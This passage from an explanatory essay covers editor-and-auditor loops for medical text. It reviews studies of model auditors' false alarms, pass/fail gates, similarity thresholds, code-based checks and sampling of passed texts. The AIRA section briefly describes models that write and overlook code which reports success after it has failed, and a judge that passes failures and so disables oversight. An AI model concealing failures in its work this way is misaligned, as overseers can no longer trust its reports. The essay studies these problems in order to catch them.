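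Deleting the editor's reasoning about the draft can't break this condition, because that reasoning is not part of $w$. But the conversation may also contain source material. If the doctor explained halfway through that "biweekly" meant twice a week, that explanation is part of the source, and the builder has to copy it there before discarding the conversation.

The condition also explains an apparent disagreement between the two sets of experiments. In *Cross-Context Review*, Claude scored lower when its fresh conversation included the original request, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Song found a similar pattern in two Gemini models, which scored 2.2 and 3.0 points higher without the request, while GPT-5.4's score barely changed. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and one of them shrinks if failed runs are counted another way. A reviewer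 could recognise many of the errors planted in these texts without seeing the request, such as a function that counted Saturdays as working days. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that the auditor did better when shown the source, but not when shown the user's question.

Giving the auditor more material doesn't always improve its checking. In one test, using only the most relevant 11 percent of the source caught 98 percent as many errors as using all of it. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors caught by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 percent of the gain in precision from providing the article. A builder who gives the auditor last year's approved leaflet along with the new source could run into the same problem.

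Giving the auditor only part of the source is riskier when it has to find omissions. Kumar and colleagues kept the passages closest to the claims being checked. If the editor left out a warning, no claim in the draft corresponds to it, so this method might discard the source sentence that would have revealed the omission. For an edited leaflet, giving the auditor the whole source is safer.

### When the editor acts on every finding

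A poor auditor can cause new errors as well as miss existing ones. If it works without the source, it may report a contradiction between "half a tablet" in one sentence and "one 10 mg tablet" in another. An editor that has to act on every finding will then change a correct dose.

Kumar and colleagues measured this kind of harm in a revision loop. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, responded to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each response, and the model that had written it then revised it once. In the main test, the auditor saw the response but no part of the instruction, which is an unusual disadvantage.

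| Feedback to the editor | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None, first draft | 84% |
| Report from an auditor that couldn't see the instruction | 70% |
| A bare request to revise | 87% |
| A program's list of the requirements that had failed | 90% |

Responses were better when the editor received feedback with no useful content than when it received the auditor's report. The loss from using the report grew over further rounds. It was nearly as large when the auditor could see the user's request but not the requirements, and it also occurred with an auditor from another model family. When the auditor could see all the requirements, the loop improved the responses by about 5 points. On factual questions, an auditor without the supporting material also left the answers worse than before, but on arithmetic the loss could have been due to chance.

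A simple calculation shows why false alarms are so damaging. Suppose a draft meets $n$ requirements and breaks $m$. The auditor catches a share $c$ of the broken ones, and the editor repairs a share $g$ of those. The auditor also raises false alarms about a share $f$ of the requirements that the draft already meets, and the editor breaks a share $b$ of these in response. The change in the number of requirements met is

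$$\Delta = m\,c\,g - n\,f\,b$$

The first drafts met 84 of every 100 requirements and failed 16. Even with a perfect list of failures, the editors gained only 6, so $g$ was about 0.375. With the auditor that lacked the instruction, the number met fell from 84 to 70. If that auditor could prompt at most 6 repairs, the editors broke between 14 and 20 requirements that the first drafts had met.

The formula also gives the false alarm rate at which a loop stops helping. If the auditor catches every failure and the editor spoils half of the satisfied requirements it needlessly tries to fix, that rate is $f = 6/(84 \times 0.5)$, or about 14 percent. For a better draft, with 98 requirements met and 2 broken, it is about 1.5 percent. An auditor that helps with a rough first draft can therefore harm a good one with the same accuracy. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the auditor wrongly flagged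 55.3 percent of the satisfied requirements. Stating what would count as acceptable lowered this to 40.5 percent but didn't improve the revised responses.

The study deserves some caution because it is a preprint from a company, Hosho, and its editors were small models. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 specific predictions before running the experiments, but in a private repository. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their numerical targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. The comparison in the revision loop is still convincing because a program scored the responses and the differences are large.

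### Better findings, and the right to contest them

Changing the format of the auditor's output can remove some false alarms before they reach the editor. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the auditor to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. An editor would still receive almost three unfounded complaints about a correct text. In the revision loop, they tried four kinds of report: a score, free text, a list of failed requirements, and a perfect list generated by a program. Results improved with the accuracy of the reports, not with the amount of information in them.

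Severity labels can help an editor sort findings, but acting only on the serious ones can leave real errors uncorrected. In Song's records of Claude's reviews, 54.5 percent of the findings that matched a planted error were labelled major or critical, compared with 28.2 percent of those that didn't. A fresh review found about 1.4 planted errors per text and reported 3.1 other findings, some of which may have been real faults. If the same percentages apply to fresh reviews, an editor that acted only on major and critical findings would handle roughly 0.8 planted errors and 0.9 other findings per text. It would skip most of the other findings, but also nearly half of the planted errors the auditor had found.

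A format can also create false findings. Brilliant observed informally that models tend to give a balance of good and bad points whatever the quality of the text, and that they invented merits for poor manuscripts to fill the expected space. GPT-4o likewise reported six errors when its prompt told it to expect six. The auditor therefore needs an explicit option to report no findings.

Letting the editor contest findings might reduce false alarms, but someone then has to decide who is right. If the editor decides, it can dismiss correct findings. Guey and Bougault's writers rejected 15.3 percent of fixes that a program had verified. If the auditor decides after reading the editor's defence, its context again contains the reasoning that the fresh conversation was meant to exclude. In Brilliant's informal observations, critics softened their judgements under these conditions.

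The closest experiment is in Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which used 30 texts with 150 planted errors. The auditor asked questions about the text, received the author's answers and reviewed the text again. A single review without this exchange scored 37.6 out of 100 and beat all four longer versions. Song later summarised the result as a 62 percent rise in false alarms from extra rounds, with no more errors found. The score of 37.6 is close to the best of the three runs in *Cross-Context Review*, where the average was 28.6, so the longer versions may have been compared with an unusually lucky run. The exchange also began with the auditor's questions, not an editor's objections, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when an editor contests the auditor's findings.

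It is safer to let the editor mark a finding as disputed and cite the source sentence that supports the draft. A new call to the model then receives the finding, the draft passage and the full source, but not the editor's argument. Huang and Yang's mathematics loop has a similar optional step, in which the model deletes reported faults that aren't real. None of these studies measured how many false alarms such a step removes in audits of edited prose, or how many correct findings it also deletes. If the editor misread the source, the new call may repeat the mistake and wrongly side with the editor.

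For medical text, a person can settle the disputes. In the cancer-guideline audit, Knauer and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per guideline to check everything the models had flagged, and running the models cost less than 50 cents. The check is worth that time and money because it can stop an editor from changing a correct dose, though the doctors could only check what the auditors had reported.

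## What a pass or fail verdict can guarantee

When an auditor passes a draft with no findings, nobody has a reason to look at the draft again, so its release depends entirely on the gate. A pass/fail gate releases a text only if a check returns pass, but the check can be any of three very different things:

- An instruction to the editor, such as "do not return the text until every dose matches the source". It produces no result that a program could act on, so nothing stops the text if the editor fails to comply.
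- A verdict from a language-model auditor. A fail does stop the text, but the verdict is a judgement and can be wrong.
- A computed check, in which ordinary code tests a stated property, such as whether every dose in the source also appears in the draft. If the code is correct, a pass guarantees that property and nothing else.

A model's pass guarantees nothing about an individual text. At most, a builder can measure how often passed texts have defects and report that rate.

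A pass or fail verdict gives the loop a clearer stopping rule than a score does, and it has no number that can creep upwards from round to round, as the essay scores did in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. But the auditor still applies its own threshold, and if it becomes more lenient over a long conversation, its passes look the same as before.

A bare verdict also doesn't show how sure the auditor was. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes 15 checks for code that conceals its own failures, and allows a third result, "unknown". On critical parts of a system, an unknown counts as a fail until a person has looked at it. An auditor of drug leaflets could return the same result for a source sentence it can't interpret, such as "take biweekly". If it has to choose between pass and fail, it will sometimes pass a sentence it doesn't understand.

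### A standard the editor could not measure

*Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, by Jones and colleagues, used the first kind of gate. GPT-4 rewrote 20 guidelines from the National Health Service's Injectable Medicines Guide, which is used mainly by nurses to prepare and give injections. The prompt required a score above 0.9 for semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning between the original and the rewrite, before GPT-4 could proceed. The researchers knew GPT-4 can't compute such a score, but they hoped it would interpret the requirement as an instruction to stay close to the original.

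They then computed the similarity themselves with BERTScore, a program that matches the words of two texts and returns a number, normally between 0 and 1. It uses an older language model, BERT, to represent each word in its context, but compares those representations arithmetically. The guidelines for furosemide, phenytoin and vancomycin scored 0.88, below the required level. Another three scored 0.90 after rounding, so they may have been above or below that level. GPT-4 had returned all 20 rewrites, including those that fell short.

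Three intensive care pharmacists independently compared the rewrites with the originals, which had 153 subsections in total.

| Problem | Subsections flagged by at least one pharmacist | Subsections flagged by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 | 8 |
| Addition | 7 | 0 |
| Changed meaning | 18 | 0 |

In one place, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) had become "hypertension" (high blood pressure). In another, "mg/mL" (a concentration) had become "mg" (an amount). Some subsections had lost all their content. Other changes were matters of degree, such as wording that made a possible side effect sound probable.

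The rewriting made the texts only slightly easier to read. On one readability formula, the originals required 12.3 years of education and the rewrites 12.0, and another formula showed no difference. The pharmacists found the rewrite easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the original easier in 11, but noted that the rewrite was sometimes clearer because it left information out. A pass or fail check that tested only readability would therefore have favoured some of the omissions.

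In the commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, Nelson and Wright criticise the pipeline for using one model for both editing and quality assurance. They see a tension between the two jobs, because simplifying a text often means removing content. They recommend a separate critic model, and code to check drug names, units, values and whether sections are complete.

Nelson and Wright's recommendation is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that a same-model auditor fails. The similarity requirement was in the editor's prompt, and no separate call compared the two texts and returned a verdict. GPT-4 might have flagged "hypertension" if an auditor prompt had included both versions. They also point out that GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and that newer models may do better, but they didn't test a newer model on the same guidelines.

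Some of the omissions came from a mistake in the prompt. The researchers had misread an earlier recommendation, so they included an instruction (number 9) for GPT-4 to remove infusion bag sizes. Of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions from the dilution subsections, six concerned missing bag volumes. An auditor that checked the draft against the same instructions would have had no grounds to fail it for leaving them out.

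### What a similarity threshold lets through

Jones and colleagues recommend that future systems compute the similarity outside the model and reject or redo any rewrite that scores too low. This check wouldn't have stopped most of the worst rewrites, because the pharmacists' flags were concentrated in four guidelines, only one of which scored below 0.9. The table compares these four with the only two guidelines that had no flags.

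| Guideline | BERTScore | Pharmacists' flags | Result with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone | 0.95 | Many | Pass |
| Amoxicillin | 0.91 | Many | Pass |
| Propofol | 0.91 | Many | Pass |
| Furosemide | 0.88 | Many | Fail |
| Paracetamol | 0.94 | None | Pass |
| Levetiracetam | 0.92 | None | Pass |

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Amiodarone scored higher than both unflagged guidelines, so any threshold that released those two would also have released amiodarone.

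The score misses small errors because it is an average. In simplified form, if $m_i$ is the similarity between word $i$ and its best match in the other text, the score for a text of $n$ words is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Suppose a guideline has 500 words and the rewrite changes only "hypotension" to "hypertension". If the similarity for that word falls from 1 to 0.6, BERTScore falls by 0.4/500, or 0.0008. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that the score is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the two texts are similar in vocabulary or style, as a guideline and a light edit of it are.

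The same threshold can reject good work. Jones and colleagues cite Hanna and Bojar, who report that pairs of professional translations of the same sentences scored 0.815 on average. A thorough rewrite that kept every fact could score about as low and fail, while a guideline left nearly unchanged except for a reversed warning would pass.

### Editing until every text passes

Suppose an editor has produced 1,000 texts. One hundred have a visible defect, meaning one the auditor can detect, and 50 others have an invisible defect, meaning one in the auditor's blind spot. No text has more than one defect, and the auditor raises no false alarms. The loop continues until the auditor has passed every text.

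In the first round, the auditor catches 90 of the 100 visible defects and passes the other 910 texts. The editor repairs all 90 but introduces an invisible defect in nine of those texts, for example by dropping a warning while correcting a unit. The auditor finds no defects in the repaired texts, so all 1,000 have now passed.

| | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Visible defects | 100 | 10 |
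| Invisible defects | 50 | 59 |
| All defects | 150 | 69 |
| Texts that pass the audit | 910 | 1,000 |

The loop has removed more than half of the defects, but 69 texts still have one, and 59 of those defects are invisible. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 100 percent pass rate that no defects are left. As the pass rate rose from 91 to 100 percent, the share of passed texts with a defect also rose, from 6.6 percent (60 of 910) to 6.9 percent.

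More generally, let $V$ and $I$ be the numbers of visible and invisible defects, $c$ the share of visible defects that the auditor catches, and $a$ the share of repairs that introduce an invisible defect. The number of defects left is

$$V(1-c) + I + V c\,a$$

With the numbers above, this is 10 + 50 + 9. Further audits can reduce only the first term, as in the earlier formula for repeated audits. If a repair introduces a visible defect, the auditor will probably catch it in the next round, but an invisible defect triggers no further round and stays in the text.

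Texts that fail at first and pass later deserve more suspicion than texts that pass at once. In the example, nine of the 90 repaired texts (10 percent) have a defect, compared with 6.6 percent of those that passed at once. A builder who stores only the final verdict can't tell the two groups apart, so the record should also show how many rounds each text took.

### When failures count as passes

Wrong passes do further damage if a builder uses the record of failures to improve the system. In *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a system that writes sections of research reports and turns its recurring failures into written advice, called skills, which it adds to later prompts. A program retires a skill if the sections written with it pass too rarely. Zhang and colleagues call the system a "blind curator" when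 the judge's errors stop it from retiring bad skills.

If a skill's true pass rate is $p$, and the judge reports a share $q$ of failures as passes, the pass rate the program records is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p + q(1-p)$$

In the experiments, the program retired a skill if its recorded pass rate was 45 percent or lower after enough trials. If the judge passes more than 45 percent of failures, even a skill that always fails will have a recorded pass rate too high for the program to retire it. More trials don't help, because they make the recorded rate more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

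Random errors in both directions are less harmful than errors that only pass failures. Consider a skill that truly passes 40 percent of the time. If the judge reverses 20 percent of all verdicts at random, the recorded rate is 44 percent and the program still retires the skill. If the judge instead passes 20 percent of failures and makes no other errors, the recorded rate is 52 percent and the program keeps the skill.

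Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding false passes to the verdicts of a program that checked each section's citations and structure. On a difficult set of reports, the system retired about seven skills per run when verdicts were correct, and none once the false-pass rate reached 45 percent. Report quality often did not reveal the problem. In two sets of tasks with plenty of failures, it stayed at or above the level reached with correct verdicts. It fell in some other tests, but in one of them the drop was less than two tasks, and a more sensitive comparison found no clear loss.

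The real model judge in the study behaved very differently from the simulated ones. It passed only about 1 percent of failing sections but failed about 95 percent of sound ones. Retirement still worked in this system with such a strict judge. In an editor and auditor loop, the same strictness would do much more harm, because every false alarm can lead the editor to change correct text.

The same problem could affect a hospital that improves its editor prompt by reviewing failed drafts. If the auditor passes every draft that omits the bag volume, the log contains no failures of that kind, and nobody learns that instruction 9 is wrong.

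### Where programs and models disagree

Zhang and colleagues also planted defects in 155 report sections to compare the program with a model judge from a different family. The program caught every structural defect, such as a missing summary or a citation to a source that wasn't in the evidence. This was expected, since the researchers had chosen structural defects that matched its rules. The program caught none of the reversed claims, such as "decline" in place of "growth", and only 5 percent of the altered numbers. The model judge flagged 92.7 percent of the reversed claims and 98.5 percent of the altered numbers.

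Those rates may overstate the model's ability to detect errors, because any concern it raised counted as a flag. Its scores for how well the text matched the evidence did fall significantly for both kinds of error, so it was detecting them to some degree. But its quality score barely changed when a section had a broken cross-reference or no summary. A loop that relied on that score would have released these sections, although the program caught such defects every time.

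Parris found a larger disagreement with the *AIRA* checks, which look for faults such as a function that reports success when it has failed to save the data. In three files, the program gave a fail verdict on 22 checks. The language model minimax-m2 gave a pass to 17 of these, including all 15 in two of the files. In a scan of a whole repository, the program reported 3,297 findings and the model reported none, but that comparison means little because the files didn't fit in the model's prompt.

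Parris takes the result as a sign that models overlook concealed failures both when they write code and when they audit it. That may be true, but the program's findings are based on rules of thumb, and Parris acknowledges that not every flagged pattern is a defect. Some of the model's passes may therefore have been correct. The comparison was exploratory, with one model and three complete files, and it doesn't show how a model judges code it wrote itself.

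*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) reports a less discouraging result. A model judge scored written skills for agents without seeing any test results. In 108 of 126 pairs (85.7 percent), the skill with the higher score also did better in executed tests. The judge's scores were clearly informative, but the pairs aren't 126 independent tests because many share a skill. Ranking two skills is also easier than certifying that one has no errors.

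Whether a verdict carries information depends partly on whether the auditor can do the task itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no answer key. It works out its own answer and passes the submitted one if the two agree. If there are $k$ possible answers, the judge is right with probability $c$, and its wrong answers are spread evenly, then

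$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) = c, \qquad P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

The two probabilities are equal when $c = 1/k$, the accuracy of a random guess, and a pass then gives no information about whether the answer is correct. Claude Sonnet answered 26.7 percent of five-option research mathematics questions correctly by itself. The formula predicts that it would pass 26.7 percent of correct answers and 18.3 percent of wrong ones. In practice, its scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

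They also let such judges decide which revised instructions an agent should keep. In mathematics, the agent's final score was 23.8 percent with the judge and 35.0 percent with a gate that accepted revisions at random. On factual questions, a better judge accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44 percent of the useful ones, and the final score was no better than with the random gate. These scores are rough because each gate had only two or three runs.

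Chen and colleagues' model covers only judging without evidence or a scoring guide, so it doesn't apply to an auditor that has the source. They also note that a simple local check, such as checking units, makes verification easier.

### Requiring both an audit and a test

*Sports Agent* changes its own prompts and skills only if an edit passes both an independent model's audit and a side-by-side run of the old and new versions. The audit rejects edits that the evidence doesn't support, that go beyond the problem they should fix, or that write the answer to one example into the instructions. The run shows whether the edit improves results on the target cases and whether it worsens them elsewhere. An edit that fails either check can return for revision only a limited number of times.

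The system then combines the edits that pass both checks and tests the combined version on questions it held back. It adopts the new version only if the gain is larger than the normal variation in scores, and otherwise keeps the old one. An editor and auditor loop could likewise keep the original guideline when no rewrite passes, instead of releasing the last draft.

Suppose the audit misses 30 percent of bad edits and the test misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, only 6 percent of bad edits pass both. If the audit misses every bad edit that the test misses, 20 percent pass both, the same as with the test alone. Requiring both checks also rejects more good edits. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of good edits, again independently, only 81 percent pass both.

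The two checks in *Sports Agent*, an audit and a test, may be less independent than they seem, because a language model also does much of the scoring in the test. Over 30 successive versions, the system's average score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, but some versions scored lower than the ones before them. *Sports Agent* reports results only for the complete system, not for versions with the audit alone or the test alone, so we don't know how much of the gain came from requiring both.

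### What code can check

In an edited medical text, some useful properties are easy to express as rules for a program.

| Property | What the program compares | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | Every quantity in the source and the draft | The right dose given to the wrong patients |
| Names | The drugs mentioned and their order | A false statement about the right drug |
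| Required sections | The headings and whether there is text under each | A section that has lost one warning |
| Required terms | Words on a list, such as "hypotension" | "Does not cause hypotension" |

These checks would have caught several of GPT-4's errors in the injectable medicines guidelines. A unit comparison would flag "mg" in place of "mg/mL", a section check would find the empty subsections, and a list of required terms could catch the missing "hypotension". Jones and colleagues recommend writing checks like these with clinicians, for example to verify that all medications are present and in the right order. That check would have found no errors here, since their manual check found no changes in the medication names or their order.

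Comparing numbers with the source could also have exposed the mistake about bag sizes. The program would have reported the missing volumes even though the prompt told GPT-4 to remove them, unless the builder believed instruction 9 was right and exempted bag volumes from the comparison.

The tablet instruction shows how a simple rule can go wrong. Its source contains the quantities 10 mg, age 75, half a tablet and two tablets. The first draft keeps the first three but says "don't double up" instead of "do not take two tablets". A program that looks for every quantity would report that "two tablets" is missing, which is a false alarm. It would miss the draft's omission of patients with kidney disease, because they have no number attached to them. To catch that omission, someone would have to read the source carefully enough to add "kidney disease" to the list of required terms.

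A program can also confirm that two values agree when both are wrong. *Sports Agent* once reported that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had 920 career regular-season wins. The answer matched the result of its database query, so a check that compared the two would have passed it. But the query had counted 84 games in which Bryant didn't play, and the correct figure was 836.

It is hard to determine with code whether a new sentence makes a side effect sound more likely or weakens a warning, so those questions need a person or a language-model auditor. It makes sense to run the computed checks first, because they take little compute and the auditor can then concentrate on meaning. After every edit, the program should compare the texts again and the auditor should read the changed passage, because an editor given only the message that "500 mL" is missing can pass the check by putting it in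 the wrong sentence.

### Reading a sample of what passed

None of these gates shows how many errors it misses. To find out, someone has to read texts that passed, as the internist did with 100 accepted claims in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues. The sample must be random, and the reader should not see the auditor's comments.

In the example of 1,000 texts, a sample of 100 would contain about seven defects on average, which would quickly disprove the impression given by a 100 percent pass rate. A sample of 20 is much less useful, because it would contain no defects about a quarter of the time. If a reader finds no defects in $n$ texts, the highest defect rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

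$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reader finds no defects in a sample of 100 texts, the defect rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. With a sample of 300, it could be as high as about 1 percent. Both figures assume that the reader catches every defect.

The pharmacists' results suggest that a single reader will miss some defects. In the guideline study, 36 of the 55 flagged problems were flagged by only one of the three pharmacists, and on average each pharmacist flagged about half of the 55. Some of the differences may be disagreements about what matters clinically, but if a reader notices only half of the defects, the sample of 100 texts will appear to contain three or four instead of seven. Having two people read the same texts independently gives a better estimate and shows how much one reader misses.

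Sampling can also reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to check for. A reader who notices missing bag volumes in two guidelines can ask for a rule that checks bag volumes in all the others. Without such a rule, errors outside the sample remain. An estimated defect rate may be enough to decide whether a pipeline is worth using, but a nurse preparing an injection relies on one guideline. Jones and colleagues therefore advise authors not to use current models to revise guidelines unless they carefully check the rewritten text for omissions, additions and changes in meaning.
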